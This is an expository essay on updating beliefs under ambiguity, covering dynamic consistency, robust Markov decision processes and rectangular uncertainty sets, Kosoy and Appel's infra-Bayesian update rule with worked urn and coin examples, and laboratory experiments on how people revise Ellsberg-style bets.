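Rectangularity depends on the order in which information arrives, too. If the agent will be told whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, and "black or yellow" keeps its value of 2/3. The same bet on the same urn is therefore worth 2/3 or 0 depending on which announcement the agent expects. For the two coins, the enlarged set gives heads any probability from 0 to 1 before the announcement, as van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires, so the agent won't pay anything for a ticket on a coin it knows to be fair.

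### The stricter condition for capacities

Dynamic consistency is more restrictive for agents that use a Choquet integral. Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker connected it with additivity in 1998, and Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey extended the result in 2005. If the capacity is convex, dynamic consistency requires the weights of the possible announcements to add up to 1. In 2012, Eichberger and colleagues studied agents that take a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utility and update by the Fagin-Halpern rule. They found that the same condition applies to the convex capacity from which both extremes come, except perhaps when the two extremes get equal weight.

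Dominiak and Lefort dropped the convexity assumption and proved that, for any Choquet agent that obeys consequentialism, unambiguous announcements are necessary as well as sufficient for dynamic consistency, and that the agent must then update by the simple ratio. The Fagin-Halpern and Dempster-Shafer formulas give the same result as the simple ratio on unambiguous events, so the choice among these rules doesn't matter there. On the urn, the weights of "yellow" and "not yellow" add up to 1/3, while those of "red" and "black or yellow" add up to 1.

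A convex capacity that meets the condition has the form

v(D) = Σ qₖ · vₖ(D ∩ Eₖ),

where the qₖ are ordinary probabilities for the announcements and each vₖ is a convex capacity on the outcomes still possible after announcement k. The agent can be as unsure as it likes about what lies behind an announcement, but it needs exact odds for which announcement it will hear.

A rectangular belief set has no such restriction. On the urn, it allows any probability of "not yellow" between 1/3 and 1, and no capacity can reproduce it. The lowest probabilities it gives to each event do form a convex capacity, but the core of that capacity also contains the distribution with 1/9 on red, 5/9 on black and 1/3 on yellow. Under this distribution, red has probability 1/6 given "not yellow", while every member of the rectangular set makes it at least 1/3. A Choquet agent with this capacity is more cautious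 than the maxmin agent and is also dynamically inconsistent.

Eichberger and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that updating leave the agent's balance between pessimism and optimism unchanged. This allows the agent to put a weight δ on complete ignorance and 1 − δ on the formula above, whereas full dynamic consistency requires δ = 0. After an announcement that had probability q, the weight on ignorance grows to δ/(δ + (1 − δ)q). With δ = 0.1 and q = 0.1, it rises from 0.1 to about 0.53, so an unlikely announcement makes the agent doubt its whole picture of the situation.

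### Planning with uncertain transitions

The theory's main practical use is in planning for agents that act repeatedly. The standard model of such an agent is a Markov decision process. In state s, the agent takes an action a, moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises its expected total discounted reward.

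In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that the transition probabilities P lie in some set. It applies the maxmin rule to policies, choosing one that maximises the lowest expected total reward over that set. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) traces the model to 1973. It became widely used after 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui developed it for state-action rectangular sets, in which the transition probabilities of each state-action pair vary independently of those of every other pair.

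For them, the value v(s) of starting in state s satisfies the robust Bellman equation

v(s) = max over a of [ min over P(s, a) of Σ P(s, a, s′) · (r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′)) ],

where the sum runs over the next states s′. As in Epstein and Schneider's recursion, the minimum concerns only the next step. The agent can start from any guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each round shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. The best policy assigns one action to each state and never needs to look back at what happened earlier.

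A more permissive version, called s-rectangular, lets the transition probabilities vary independently between states but allows links between the probabilities for different actions in the same state. A designer can build such a set by estimating the transition probabilities and setting a separate margin of error for each state. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), much of the theory and most applications have used the state-action version, but many of its good properties carry over to the s-rectangular version.

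An example from Grand-Clément shows how much those links matter. From a starting state, the agent chooses between two actions. The next state is either good, which pays 1, or bad, which pays nothing, and the agent then returns to the start. The first action leads to the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p can be anything from 0 to 1. If the agent always takes the same action, it might never reach the good state. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin each time, it reaches the good state half the time whatever p is. With γ = 0.9, that guarantees an expected discounted total of 2.37.

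A designer who wants the simpler Bellman equation has to let the two actions vary independently. The enlarged set then includes the case where both actions are certain to lead to the bad state, so no policy guarantees anything and the agent is indifferent between all policies. Enlarging the set loses the information that one action is good whenever the other is bad, just as enlarging the set for the urn loses the number of red balls.

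### One parameter that stays the same

Rectangularity most often fails because a single unknown quantity stays fixed. For example, the friction of a floor affects a robot in every room, and a patient's unknown response to a drug affects every dose. Yanç (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*, points out that such a parameter is drawn once and so links the transitions after different histories. An agent that picks the worst value afresh at each step solves the problem for the rectangular enlargement of its beliefs.

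Epstein and Schneider describe a random walk that moves up or down by one at each step, where the agent knows only a range for the probability of moving up. Suppose that range is 0.4 to 0.6, and a bet pays 1 if the first two steps go in opposite directions. If one fixed probability p governs both steps, the bet is worth 2p(1 − p), which is at least 0.48. In the rectangular set, the probability of moving up may be 0.6 after a step up and 0.4 after a step down, so the bet's minimum value falls to 0.4. That value is right if each step is separately ambiguous, as Epstein and Schneider assume, but too low for an agent that knows the odds never change.

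The same thing happens when a designer uses relative entropy, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to limit how far the truth can depart from a reference model in total. A larger departure on one branch leaves less room for departures on the others. In the rectangular enlargement, the worst case can have, on every branch at once, the largest departure that the total limit would have allowed there. Epstein and Schneider know of no sensible choice that this enlargement rules out, though they say they cannot prove that none exists. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent keep the total limit and change the updating instead. They first find the worst distribution for the agent's optimal plan. After each piece of news, they keep only distributions whose remaining departure from the reference model is no larger than that of this worst distribution. The agent's later beliefs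 then depend on what it planned, as they do for some resolute agents.

A shared parameter can also reproduce the urn's reversal inside a decision process. Grand-Clément gives an example where the agent starts in state A or B with equal probability and acts once. The same unknown p, between 0 and 1, affects the rewards in both states. In A, the best action has an expected reward of 1 − p. In B, the agent can take a reward of 0 or accept a gamble that wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise, for an expected reward of 2p − 1.

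- If it always refuses the gamble in B, its expected reward is (1 − p)/2, which is 0 at worst.
- If it accepts the gamble half the time, its expected reward is (1 − p)/2 + (2p − 1)/4 = 1/4, whatever p is.

The gamble gives a high reward for exactly those values of p that make the reward in state A low, so the agent plans to accept it half the time. If the agent then finds itself in B, the reward it would have earned in A no longer counts, and accepting half the time could lose 1/2 on average, so it refuses. The off-branch value again causes the change of plan. If the designer lets p take separate values in A and B, the agent plans to refuse from the start and sticks to that, but its guarantee drops from 1/4 to 0.

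### When memory helps

An agent that faces a fixed parameter can also learn about it, but rectangular planning does not allow for this. In the example with the good and bad states, if the agent knows that p is either exactly 0 or exactly 1, it should toss a coin to choose its action on the first visit, see where it ends up, and then always take the action that leads to the good state. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees a total of 4.29, compared with 2.37 for the best policy without memory.

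If p can take any value between 0 and 1, the guarantee falls back to 2.37 and memory is useless. When p is 1/2, both actions lead to the good state half the time, so observation doesn't help. Knowing that p is 1/2 differs from giving p = 0 and p = 1 a chance of 1/2 each, because an agent with the second belief expects the first visit to reveal which value is correct.

Grand-Clément proves that for any closed, convex, s-rectangular set, some memoryless policy achieves the highest possible guarantee. A standard robust agent therefore gains nothing, by its own measure, from remembering what it has seen. For general sets, an optimal policy always exists but may have to depend on the entire history. An agent that accepts a small loss can stop using its memory after finitely many steps, but the number of steps grows as the permitted loss shrinks.

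### What can be computed

Without rectangularity, even calculating the worst-case return of a fixed policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément presents a proof, adapted from work by Joel Goh and colleagues, that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for many problems that have no known one. The result holds even when the belief set is convex and described by a short list of linear constraints.

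The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network of n points joined by one-way roads has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. The points become states, and the agent has no choices and receives a reward of 1 whenever it is at its starting point. An adversary sets the transition probabilities along the roads to keep the agent away from the start for as long as possible. The probabilities on the roads into each point must add up to 1, as must those on the roads out, so the agent takes at most n steps on average to get back to the start. Its worst-case return is then as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when such a round trip exists. Without the constraint on incoming roads, the adversary could choose the probabilities at each point separately, and the calculation would be easy.

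*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a hardness result of this kind from 2013 as the reason researchers usually assume rectangularity, and it makes the same assumption. In general, the assumption can't be relaxed much. Grand-Clément shows that, for convex sets, a robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is rectangular in the sense that matches the equation. The proof uses the equivalent condition that, for any assignment of values to the possible transitions, a single member of the set is the worst one in every state.

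A designer can still apply the Bellman equation to a set that fails this test. The calculation will converge, but it will solve the problem for the rectangular enlargement of the set, and nothing in the output will show this. If the true transition probabilities lie in the original set, they also lie in the larger one, so the policy will still earn at least its calculated guarantee on average. But that guarantee may be far below what the agent could have had, and in the example of the two actions it was zero.

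Some non-rectangular sets have enough structure to be manageable, and Grand-Clément's notes cover several. In one class, all the transition distributions are mixtures of a few shared factors that vary independently. In another, called "lightning does not strike twice", the environment can depart from a nominal model only a limited number of times. The agent then includes the number of departures so far in its current state and plans one step at a time as before. Because this count captures how the uncertainties are linked, the agent avoids some of the caution that full rectangularity would add.

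## Infra-Bayesian updating, which keeps the value of what did not happen

In the urn example, the yellow balls link the agent's uncertainties. The agent can preserve that link by recording what its plan would have earned if the ball had been yellow. It then sticks to its plans while still knowing that exactly 30 balls are red, but it has to give up consequentialism.

Infra-Bayesianism makes this record part of the agent's beliefs. The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel published this theory of learning agents in 2020. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that they started with ordinary belief sets and moved to more general objects to get a dynamically consistent update.

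### A coin and two environments

Someone tosses a fair coin. The agent sees the result, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. The agent is in one of two environments, COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and has no probability distribution over the two.

| Coin | Agent says | Reward in COPY | Reward in REVERSE HEADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | "Heads" | 1 | 0 |
| Heads | "Tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | "Heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
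| Tails | "Tails" | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent can choose among four policies before the toss.

| Policy | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Under the maxmin rule, the agent plans always to say "tails".

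Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this result a probability of 1/2, so prior-by-prior updating and maximum likelihood updating both keep the two environments. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The lowest value is 0 for both answers, so the agent is indifferent between them, although before the toss it valued the policy that says "tails" here twice as highly as the one that says "heads".

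The missing information is what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails. The agent would have said "tails", which contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these values to what each answer contributes after heads gives the following totals.

| After heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
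| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent prefers "tails" by the same margin as before the toss. Its plan already does well in COPY when the coin lands tails, so after heads it protects itself against REVERSE HEADS.

Kosoy and Appel allow only deterministic policies, because the environment might be able to read or bias the agent's source of randomness. If the agent has a private source of randomness, prior-by-prior updating leads it to choose a worse policy, rather than just leaving it indifferent. The best policy is to say "tails" after tails and, after heads, to say "tails" three times out of four, which guarantees 0.625. An agent that has updated prior by prior says "tails" only half the time after heads, and a policy of doing so guarantees only 0.5.

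### Why each distribution needs a scale and a constant

In the coin example, both environments made the evidence equally likely. Suppose instead that an agent considers two distributions possible, p and q, and observes an event with probability 0.5 under p and 0.01 under q. It must choose between two options. Option 1 yields 0.8 if p is right and 0.2 if q is right, while option 2 yields 0.2 if p is right and 0.8 if q is right. Had the agent observed anything else, it would have received 0.5 whichever distribution was right.

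Prior-by-prior updating treats p and q alike, so each option is worth 0.2 at worst. Multiplying each distribution's payoffs by the probability it gave the evidence, without rescaling afterwards, distinguishes the two but makes the payoffs under q tiny. Because the maxmin rule uses the smallest value, the agent then considers only q, the distribution that predicted the evidence badly. Adding each distribution's off-branch value, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for p and 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495 for q, corrects this.

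| Method | Option 1 under p and q | Option 2 under p and q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior by prior | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | Either |
| Scale only | 0.4, 0.002 | 0.1, 0.008 | Option 2 |
| Scale and constant | 0.65, 0.497 | 0.35, 0.503 | Option 1 |

Under q, almost all of the agent's expected reward comes from observations it did not make, so its current choice hardly affects that total. But the correction depends on those rewards. If the agent would have earned nothing after any other observation, both constants are zero and it chooses option 2, as it would have planned in advance.

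Kosoy and Appel therefore replace each distribution with a pair (m, b). The measure m gives each state a weight, but the weights need not add up to 1, and the constant b is zero or more. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a set H of such pairs gives an act f the value

V(f) = the lowest Σ m(s)·f(s) + b over the pairs (m, b) in H.

An infradistribution is a closed convex set of pairs (m, b) that meets some technical conditions and under which an act that always pays 0 is worth 0 and an act that always pays 1 is worth 1. An ordinary belief set is the special case in which every m adds up to 1 and every b is 0. Kosoy and Appel call this case crisp.

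Two different sets of pairs can give every act the same value. To treat them as the same belief, Kosoy and Appel add to each set every pair that never lowers the minimum. Some of the added measures have negative weights, but the constants offset them. Each infradistribution then corresponds to exactly one function V. V never falls when payoffs rise, and it values a mixture of two acts at least as highly as the average of their values, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion. For an ordinary probability distribution, a mixture is worth exactly the average.

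### The update and why it is consistent

Let E be the event the agent learns, and let V(f, g) be the advance value of an act that pays f if E occurs and g if it doesn't. Here g is what the agent's plan would have paid outside E. The raw update changes each pair in two ways:

- m keeps its weights on the states in E and loses the rest.
- b increases by Σ m(s)·g(s), summed over the states outside E.

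The lowest value of f over the new pairs is exactly V(f, g), because the update has only moved part of each sum into the constant. The agent then rescales so that 0 is again worth 0 and 1 is worth 1:

V_E(f) = [V(f, g) − V(0, g)] / [V(1, g) − V(0, g)].

In the coin example, V(0, g) is 0.25 and V(1, g) is 0.75. After heads, saying "heads" is worth (0.25 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0 and saying "tails" is worth (0.5 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5. For a single probability distribution, the off-branch part cancels and the formula reduces to the expected value of f given E.

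Writing S for the denominator and rearranging gives

V(f, g) = V(0, g) + S·V_E(f).

A plan's value before the update is thus a fixed term from outside E plus S times its value conditional on E. Two plans that yield the same g outside E share both the fixed term and S. If S is positive, the agent therefore ranks them the same way before and after learning E, as dynamic consistency requires.

The argument does not depend on V being a minimum, so an agent that assumed the best case could be made consistent in the same way. Kosoy uses the worst case because it guarantees that, if the true environment belongs to a hypothesis the agent can learn, the agent will in the long run earn at least the amount it can secure under that hypothesis.

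The update is undefined when S is zero, meaning that nothing the agent could earn if E occurs would raise its worst case. A Bayesian has this problem only with events of probability zero. In the example of the urn with 0 to 60 black balls, S is zero for the event "yellow" if the agent would earn nothing from red or black, because the urn might contain no yellow balls. The agent was already indifferent about what to do after drawing yellow, so the undefined update doesn't contradict its plan, but it leaves the agent with no guidance on how to act. If red and black would each have paid 1, S is 2/3 and the update is defined.

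In the urn example, suppose yellow pays x, between 0 and 1, and the agent hears "not yellow". Two pairs then determine all the values of the updated infradistribution.

| Urn | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 black balls, no yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| No black balls, 60 yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 2x/3 |

After rescaling, a bet on red is worth 1/(1 + 2x) and a bet on black 2x/(1 + 2x).

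| Yellow pays | Red | Black | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Red |
| 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | Red |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.7 | 0.417 | 0.583 | Black |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | Black |

The switch comes at x = 0.5, exactly where the agent's advance plan changes from red to black. The weights at x = 0 match the simple ratio rule, which assumes the worst payoff outside E, and those at x = 1 match the Dempster-Shafer rule, which assumes the best. A designer who fixes g at either extreme regardless of the plan's payoffs loses the guarantee of consistency. *The ex-Ante non-optimality of the Dempster-Schafer updating rule for ambiguous beliefs* shows this for the Dempster-Shafer rule, which is in general not optimal when judged in advance.

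If g is held fixed, the order in which the agent receives information does not matter. Whether it learns "not yellow" or "not green" first, after learning both it evaluates acts that yield f if the ball is neither colour and g otherwise. Under maximum likelihood updating, the order can matter.

Kosoy and Appel extend the rule to unreliable evidence. If state s produces the observation with probability L(s), the agent evaluates an act that yields L(s)·f(s) + (1 − L(s))·g(s) in each state s. The rest of the calculation is unchanged.

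### A prior over several hypotheses

An agent that assumed the worst about everything would learn little, and readers of Kosoy and Appel's work worried that it would spend its time preparing for a stroke or a meteor. But an infra-Bayesian agent can hold many infradistributions as hypotheses and give them ordinary prior probabilities. If hypothesis i has prior probability wᵢ and values acts by Vᵢ, the agent's overall value is

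V(f) = Σ wᵢ·Vᵢ(f).

The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses. When the agent learns E, it updates each hypothesis separately and gives hypothesis i a new weight proportional to wᵢ·Sᵢ, where Sᵢ = Vᵢ(1, g) − Vᵢ(0, g). If every hypothesis is a single distribution, Sᵢ is the probability that hypothesis i gave to E, and the update is Bayes' rule.

Suppose one hypothesis about the urn allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60, another fixes the number at 30, and each has prior probability 1/2. The agent hears "not yellow". If yellow pays nothing, Sᵢ is the lowest probability each hypothesis gives to the announcement. This is 1/3 for the first hypothesis and 2/3 for the second, so the first hypothesis's weight falls to 1/3. If yellow pays 1, Sᵢ is the highest probability, which is 1 for the first and 2/3 for the second, so the first hypothesis's weight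 rises to 3/5. The direction of the update changes with the payoff for yellow because Sᵢ measures how much the agent has at stake on E under a hypothesis, which depends only partly on how well the hypothesis predicted E.

A hypothesis under which every choice leads to the same result has no influence on what the agent does. If the agent gives 5% weight to "anything could happen, including a fatal meteor", that hypothesis gives every act a value of zero, so the agent bases its decision on the other 95%. A meteor that brought bliss whatever the agent did would also have no influence. If a choice such as saying goodbye to one's family would still make a small difference under the threat of a meteor, the hypothesis affects the decision only in proportion to that difference and its 5% weight.

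The agent is still pessimistic about whatever a hypothesis leaves open. For example, an agent predicting coin tosses can learn a fixed bias, but no strategy helps if the bias may change before every toss.

### Earlier versions of the rule

The formula is older than infra-Bayesianism. Gilboa and Schmeidler's updates compare acts in the same way, but with a fixed act h in place of g. *Conditional preferences and updating* (Wang, 2003) reports their result that a Choquet agent updated this way is still a Choquet agent only if h gives the best or worst possible outcome outside E, which is why the general version needs new objects.

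The urn shows the problem in the intermediate case. If yellow pays 0.3, then after "not yellow" a ticket that pays 1 on black is worth 0.375, the same as a ticket that pays 0.3 on black. Once black pays more than yellow, the worst urn is the one with no black balls, so a larger prize on black adds nothing. Neither a Choquet integral nor the maxmin rule over a belief set can give these values, because under both, scaling the prize scales the ticket's value by the same factor. The pairs can, because their constants depend on the 0.3 that yellow would have paid.

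Another line of work sets h to the payoff of the agent's own plan. Hanany and Klibanoff (2008), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, describe a rule that Mark Machina and David Schmeidler adapted from Machina's earlier proposal. After learning E, the agent ranks each act f by the value it assigned, before the news, to an act that pays what f pays on E and what the plan pays elsewhere. This is the raw infra-Bayesian update. Hanany and Klibanoff object that the updated preferences may no longer belong to the class the agent started in. They argue that if a model's properties are appealing before the news, it would be odd for them to stop being appealing afterwards. They therefore look for consistent rules under which a maxmin agent remains one.

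They had found such rules in earlier work. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, apply Bayes' rule to only part of the belief set and let the plan and the available acts determine which part. Their urn holds 120 balls. With its colours renamed to match the urn used so far, 40 are red, between 30 and 50 are black, and the rest are yellow. The agent makes the usual choices, planning red when yellow pays nothing and black when yellow pays 1. After "not yellow", prior-by-prior updating gives red a probability between 4/9 and 4/7, and the agent bets on red in both problems. Under the consistent rule that discards the least, it keeps these probabilities instead:

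- 1/2 to 4/7 for red, if yellow pays nothing
- 4/9 to 1/2 for red, if yellow pays 1

To construct a consistent rule, one finds a distribution in the belief set under which the plan is still the best available choice given E. The updated set must contain that distribution and may contain any others under which the plan's conditional value is at least as high, so the agent discards the distributions under which its plan does worst.

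In this example, an agent could keep its beliefs from depending on the problem by always giving red a probability of exactly 1/2. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a hedge that pays 19/36 on both red and black and whatever the problem specifies on yellow. The agent does not choose the hedge in advance in either problem. To keep rejecting it after learning "not yellow", the agent must give red a probability of at least 19/36 in one problem and at most 17/36 in the other, so no single belief set works for both.

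Keeping the agent within the maxmin model also limits how consistent it can be. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the plan remain at least as good as the other available acts that pay the same outside E. They prove that no rule of their kind can preserve the whole ranking of those acts, or protect the plan against acts that were never available. Suppose yellow pays 1, and consider four acts on the 120-ball urn.

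| Red pays | Black pays | Value in advance | Value after "not yellow" if red's lowest probability is 4/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 17/6 | 29/7 |
| 4.25 | 4 | 17/6 | 29/7 |
| 5.75 | 2 | 17/6 | 29/7 |
| 7.75 | 0 | 17/6 | 31/7 |

The first act stays at least as good as the second and third only if the lowest probability is 4/7, but the fourth act is then better than the first. Before updating, the worst urn has 30 black balls for the first three acts, which pay more on black than on yellow, and 50 for the fourth, which pays less on black than on yellow. A belief set over red and black alone no longer includes this comparison between the black and yellow payoffs. The infra-Bayesian pairs retain it, so all four acts stay equal and the agent keeps its entire ranking of acts that share the plan's payoffs outside E.

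Infra-Bayesianism therefore enlarges the class of models to meet the objection about changing models. Kosoy and Appel prove that updating an infradistribution gives another infradistribution, apart from some technical tidying up, as long as the update is defined. But an agent that begins with an ordinary belief set generally doesn't have one after updating.

Hanany and Klibanoff also treat agents that put probabilities on the possible urns but dislike variation in expected value between them. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red, either 20 or 40 are black with equal probability, and the rest are yellow. Once the agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule gives the urn with 20 black balls a probability of 0.417. For one moderate degree of ambiguity aversion, their consistent rule gives it 0.459 if the agent had planned to bet on red when yellow paid nothing,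 and 0.376 if it had planned to bet on black when yellow paid 1. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom later published algorithms for the maxmin rules in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (2011), and they describe these algorithms as easy to implement.

Kosoy and Appel knew little of this literature when they began, and at first they counted the extra constant and the consistent update it allows among their innovations. Kosoy later acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already given the correct rule, expressed as an ordering of acts, and claimed only some advantages for the new formulation. In the interview with AXRP, she credited the use of convex sets to the existing theory of imprecise probability. She sees the main novelty as the connection with reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, along with applications to problems in which something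 predicts the agent's choices.

### What the updated belief depends on

Unlike a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent can't pass its updated beliefs to someone with different goals to use unchanged, because the constants in those beliefs are amounts of its own utility. For the urn with 30 red balls out of 90, the agent's value for a bet on red after "not yellow" falls from 1 to 1/3 as the payoff on yellow rises, even though the urn and the announcement stay the same. If the agent's goals change after the update, it has to redo the update from its original beliefs.

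The belief also depends on the plan, so what the agent should do on one branch depends on what it would have done on the other. In the coin example, suppose the agent had mistakenly planned to say "heads" after tails. Its off-branch values would be 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After heads, saying "heads" would then total 0.5 and 0.25, and saying "tails" would total 0 and 0.75. The lowest totals are 0.25 and 0, so the agent should now say "heads".

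So the agent must know its plan for branches it will never visit, and what that plan would have earned under each of its distributions. An agent that knows this could just follow the plan. Kosoy told AXRP that ordinary belief sets work for a resolute agent, which chooses its whole policy in advance and sticks to it. She has since doubted that the update rule was necessary and given more weight to good learning algorithms. The update still lets the agent replace its plan for the unvisited branches with one number per distribution. It also gives the agent a reason to bet on black at the moment of choice, whereas a resolute agent with ordinary beliefs has to act against its current valuation.

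### Whether the earlier self has any authority

A reader of Kosoy and Appel's account asked why the earlier self, who insists that the agent say "tails", should be right and the later self, who is indifferent, wrong. To strengthen the objection, the reader changed REVERSE HEADS so that saying "heads" after the coin lands heads pays 0.1 instead of nothing. Always saying "tails" is still the best plan, worth 0.5 against 0.3 for matching the coin. But once the coin has landed heads, "heads" seemed to the reader the better choice, because it guarantees 0.1 and "tails" guarantees nothing.

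Kosoy replied that one could raise the same doubt about Bayes' rule. Prior probabilities are subjective, so one can ask why today's beliefs should follow from yesterday's, and some philosophers deny that they should. She argued that if the earlier self could make its successors act well by its own standards, it would give a Bayesian successor Bayes' rule and an infra-Bayesian successor the new update. She added that researchers judge a learning algorithm by how much it loses compared with the best policy, measured from the starting beliefs. An algorithm built to do well on that measure should remain consistent with those beliefs.

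The comparison with Bayes' rule is imperfect, because the infra-Bayesian's later self has to count rewards it can no longer receive, while a Bayesian's can ignore everything that didn't happen and still agree with its earlier self. The reader found it hard to accept counting those rewards. But the reply is enough for someone designing an agent, because the designer decides before the coin lands and shares the earlier self's interests. Hanany and Klibanoff defend their own rules for the same reason: a decision-maker would want them if it had to adopt an update rule in advance.

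Appel answered the reader by asking about counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which the conflict arises without any ambiguity. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Kosoy explained on AXRP that, before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $500,000 − $50 = $499,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, but an agent that considers only what can still happen will refuse after heads.

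Infra-Bayesian updating makes the agent pay. Kosoy and Appel describe the predictor with two environments, one where its guess is fixed as "the agent pays" and one where it is fixed as "the agent refuses". They add an artificial rule that gives the agent an enormous reward if it proves the guess wrong. After heads, the off-branch value is $500,000 in the first environment and zero in the second.

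| After heads | Guess: the agent pays | Guess: the agent refuses | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $500,000 − $50 | Enormous | $499,950 |
| Refuse | Enormous | $0 | $0 |

The worst case is always the environment with the correct guess, so the agent reasons as if the predictor can't be wrong. The device fails when a wrong guess would prevent the agent from ever disproving it. Suppose a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him later in town. If he wrongly predicts that she won't pay, she never reaches the town and can't show that he was wrong. Kosoy and Appel can still represent this problem, but not as a set of ordinary environments.

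Kosoy allows an exception to the earlier self's authority when the earlier self has reason to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, for instance because the agent will run computations in the meantime and learn from their results. The agent's beliefs about the outside world may then change in ways the standard update rule does not permit. The changes still shouldn't be predictable, since an agent that knew which way its beliefs would move would already have moved them. If the agent also treats the results of its computations as evidence, the standard rule applies again.

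Another reader questioned whether to demand full consistency from agents with limited resources, which may have to rebuild their picture of the world when they meet something new. Money pumps typically bring an agent back to roughly where it started, and such an agent may never return there. The reader suggested that because consistency takes computation, an agent should maintain it only where someone could exploit its absence. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a requirement that the theory already meets, but she expected practical algorithms to use simplified updates. She suspected that in some settings an agent could forget everything except its current state and lose little expected utility.

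## Laboratory experiments with people

When an infra-Bayesian agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, it still takes into account what its bet would have paid on yellow. In laboratory experiments, most people who dislike ambiguity ignore that payoff and abandon their original plan. Researchers have less evidence on whether people anticipate this change, and results conflict on whether information can make a bet seem worse.

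### Which principle people drop

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, put the urn problem to 90 people in Mannheim, nearly all students. A bucket held 30 table tennis balls, 10 red and the other 20 black or yellow (colours renamed here to match the urn used so far). Each person chose between bets on red and black, and between bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". They then answered the same two questions again, supposing they had learned that the ball was not yellow. Each winning bet paid €4, and average earnings were €14 for about an hour. Subjects also rated how strongly they liked each choice. The researchers excluded six people who gave a rating of zero, treating them as indifferent.

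A consequentialist picks the same colour in both later questions, because yellow can no longer matter, while a dynamically consistent person repeats both earlier answers.

| Principles satisfied | Ambiguity averse | Neutral | Ambiguity seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | – | 21 | – |
| Consequentialism only | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| Dynamic consistency only | 6 | – | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 |

The dashes mark combinations that the design rules out. Random answers to the later questions would satisfy consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency a quarter of the time. Among the 52 subjects who were not neutral, the actual rates were 79% for consequentialism and 12% for dynamic consistency. Eleven of the 32 neutral subjects also broke at least one principle, although their first two answers fitted ordinary probabilities.

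The payment rule weakens this result. For the later questions, if a yellow ball came up, the experimenters kept drawing until they got another colour. Yellow could never pay, so "red or yellow" was the same bet as red alone. Someone who understood this, and planned each question separately by the maxmin rule, would have bet on red both times. The study would have counted that person as dynamically inconsistent, even though they had not abandoned any plan.

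The redrawing also limits what the study can show about conditioning rules. Of the 35 ambiguity-averse consequentialists, 29 bet on red, which Dominiak and colleagues count as support for prior-by-prior updating over maximum likelihood. Cohen, Gilboa, Jaffray and Schmeidler had reached a similar result in 2000 with unpaid questions. But with redrawing, a ball that isn't yellow eventually turns up whatever the mix, so the news was equally likely under every distribution. A maximum likelihood updater would therefore keep all the distributions and bet on red too.

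In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) had 157 subjects in Rotterdam bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 200 numbered cards. The bag held 66 red cards and 134 blue or yellow ones, in a mix that another participant had chosen in secret. Half the cards of each colour had odd numbers. Subjects first chose a colour to bet on if the drawn card was odd and a colour, possibly the same one, to bet on if it was even. They were then actually told whether the card was odd or even, and chose a colour again.

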